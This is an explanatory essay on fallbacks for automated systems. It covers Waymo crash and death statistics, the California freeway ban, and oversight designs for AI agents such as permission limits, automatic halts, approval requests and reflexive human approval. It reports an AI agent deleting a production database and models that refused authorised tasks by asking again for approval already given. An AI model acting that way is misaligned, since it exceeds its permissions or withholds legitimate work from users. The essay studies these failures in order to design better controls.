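*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably account for some of the reduction in injuries but not most of it.

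*Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars often braked without warning, other drivers would hit them from behind more often. In Understanding AI's review of 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48. Some of these may have followed needless braking, but rear-end crashes make up much of Waymo's total mainly because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds.

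In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was unsettled. The IIHS study has since made that position hard to defend for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates. The question is still unsettled for other companies, because they don't publish how many miles their cars drive without a human driver.

### The 275-million-mile estimate

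Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of miles without a death is

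n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95%, the rule of three again gives n as about 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, but they included a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the impact threw him into the path of another car. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

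Human drivers would average about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if the motorcyclist's death was the only one, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of one death or none over that distance. Waymo says it has driven too little to draw a conclusion about deaths.

The RAND benchmark is also a rough match because it covers all American roads, while Waymo's figures come from city streets. Waymo has also changed its software many times over those miles, so the mileage can't prove that the current version is safe. The record on serious injuries is more informative. Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A car that causes so few serious injuries probably causes fewer deaths too, unless its rare failures are unusually deadly.

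### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Freeway driving is mostly simpler than city driving, but construction and police activity look different there, and crashes at high speed do more damage.

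Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed work zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software sometimes failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Potter (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the recall report described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo returned to freeways in July.

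On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

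The cars' ability to stop did not help in the construction zones, because software that doesn't recognise a closure won't brake for it or call for remote assistance. In Simplex terms, the monitor could not detect the boundary. Three cars entered the same closure, which also shows that copies of one system can share a fault.

Waymo has had similar trouble with other unusual conditions. It recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, and Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles over driving into standing water. These cars kept going when they should have stopped, whereas most of Waymo's possible mistakes in the 78 serious crashes involved stopping too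 readily. Making the cars stop more readily could reduce failures to stop but increase unnecessary stops.

The construction zone incidents in November caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in Waymo's crash rates. Regulators found the problem by treating near misses as failures, as high-reliability organisations do. The ban worked as a fallback for the whole fleet because it returned the cars to the streets where their record is good. But the ban came months after the first incursions, and the repair had already failed once.

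### When an agent has nowhere to stop

Stopping is often not safe for a software agent in the way that parking is for a car. An agent that halts halfway through paying invoices leaves some suppliers unpaid, and there may be no record of which ones. An agent that checks card payments for fraud can't just stop either, because the bank would have to let every payment through or refuse them all. Someone has to decide in advance what the safe state is and test that the agent reaches it.

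The draft by Hsu and colleagues classifies banks' AI agents partly by who provides the fallback. Some agents need a person to approve each important action. More independent agents hand over uncertain cases, and Hsu and colleagues say the main risk arises at that handover. The most independent agents must reach a tested safe state on their own, while software blocks any action outside their limits.

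The simplest protection is to limit what an AI system has permission to do. Read-only access would have protected the database that Replit's agent deleted. If a refund agent's account can pay out no more than $100 at a time and $2,000 a day, the company can lose at most $2,000 a day in refunds, whatever goes wrong inside the model. But customers with larger claims have to wait for a person.

A company can undo changes that stay within its own systems. If an agent deletes a database, a nightly backup limits the loss to at most a day's records, provided the agent can't delete the backup too. Software can also group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, which prevents half-finished jobs. But nobody can recall a secret once a customer has read it. A company can delay messages and payments before they go out, but the delay helps only if someone finds the mistake in that time.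 Ten minutes may be enough to notice a message to the wrong person, but not a payment error that someone finds only when the accounts close at the end of the month.

An automatic halt can limit damage that builds up. For example, a program could suspend an agent after it deletes more than 50 records in an hour. The program could then pass the agent's work to a simpler system, as in the Simplex design. A refund agent might be replaced by a short program that approves small claims with a valid receipt and queues the rest for staff. Customers would get slower service, but the company would know exactly what the short program can do.

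### Asking before acting

Asking a person to confirm an action is useful when the action is hard to reverse and the person can judge it quickly. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives three reasons for an agent to pause. It may lack necessary information, as when a manager says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. It may be unable to verify that an earlier step worked. Or it may be about to make a commitment that nobody has clearly approved.

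One study tested two ways to make agents pause, using seven models and 144 simulated tasks in staff administration and computer operations. In 120 tasks, the next action was hazardous because something it required was missing. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything, including explicit approval. One method put the rules in the agent's instructions. The other used a separate program to intercept each action and a second AI model to judge whether the user had approved it. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of hazardous actions blocked and the second is the share of authorised tasks completed.

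| Model | No added rules | Rules in the instructions | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Under written rules, GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given and completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks. The separate check blocked more hazardous actions than the written rules did for every model, and it let most authorised work continue. It is also harder to bypass, because text that misleads the agent doesn't change the program around the agent.

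The second figures are rough because they come from only 24 authorised tasks, and none of the models is among today's best. Ordinary work contains far fewer hazards than these tests. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 binding actions, ten of them hazardous. At the rates in the test, the check would block about nine of the ten, and between 830 and 2,500 legitimate actions would not go through. Some of those failures may be the agent's own refusals, but a company would still need a much lower rate of needless stops.

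Each pause also requires a person's attention. If 209 requests for approval include nine that the person should refuse, someone who approves every request is right 96% of the time. That person sees little reason to change the habit, even though the monitor has prevented none of the nine failures. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose that if a bank's approval logs show people accepting requests by reflex, the bank can no longer claim that a person is controlling the agent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are approving by reflex, because most requests may deserve approval. A company could check for this by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful person would refuse.

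Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that each approval request name the exact action and what it will change, instead of asking "are you sure?", which may also help. They want the company, not the model, to decide which tools require approval. A small team can write such rules for a few tools, but a company with hundreds of tools may struggle to keep the rules complete and current.

### Where a fallback is enough

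A fallback can make an unreliable system acceptable when something other than the system's own judgement can detect the danger, and when the action can be stopped or undone with little loss. The F-16's terrain map and a spending limit both meet the first condition. A coding agent that works on a copy of a program meets the second, because its owner can throw the copy away, so it might be worth using even if it fails half the time.

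A fallback can't prevent harm when a program that reads chest scans misses a tumour, because nothing signals the mistake. Halting the program would mean sending every scan to a radiologist, which is safe but removes the reason for having the program. Wrong legal advice and leaked secrets are similar, since the harm begins as soon as someone reads the output. For these uses, either the main system has to be accurate enough by itself or an independent check has to examine every case.

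Driverless cars fall between these two groups. A car can measure its distance from an obstacle, but it has to interpret cones, floodwater and a police officer's signals, and its fallback depends on that interpretation. Limiting the cars to familiar streets avoids many of these situations, though those streets also have floods and school buses.

Fallbacks also need their own tests. In the earlier example, the monitor caught nine real failures in 10,000 jobs. If the fallback worked all nine times, its true failure rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. A company can learn more by deliberately triggering the fallback many times in drills that resemble real emergencies.
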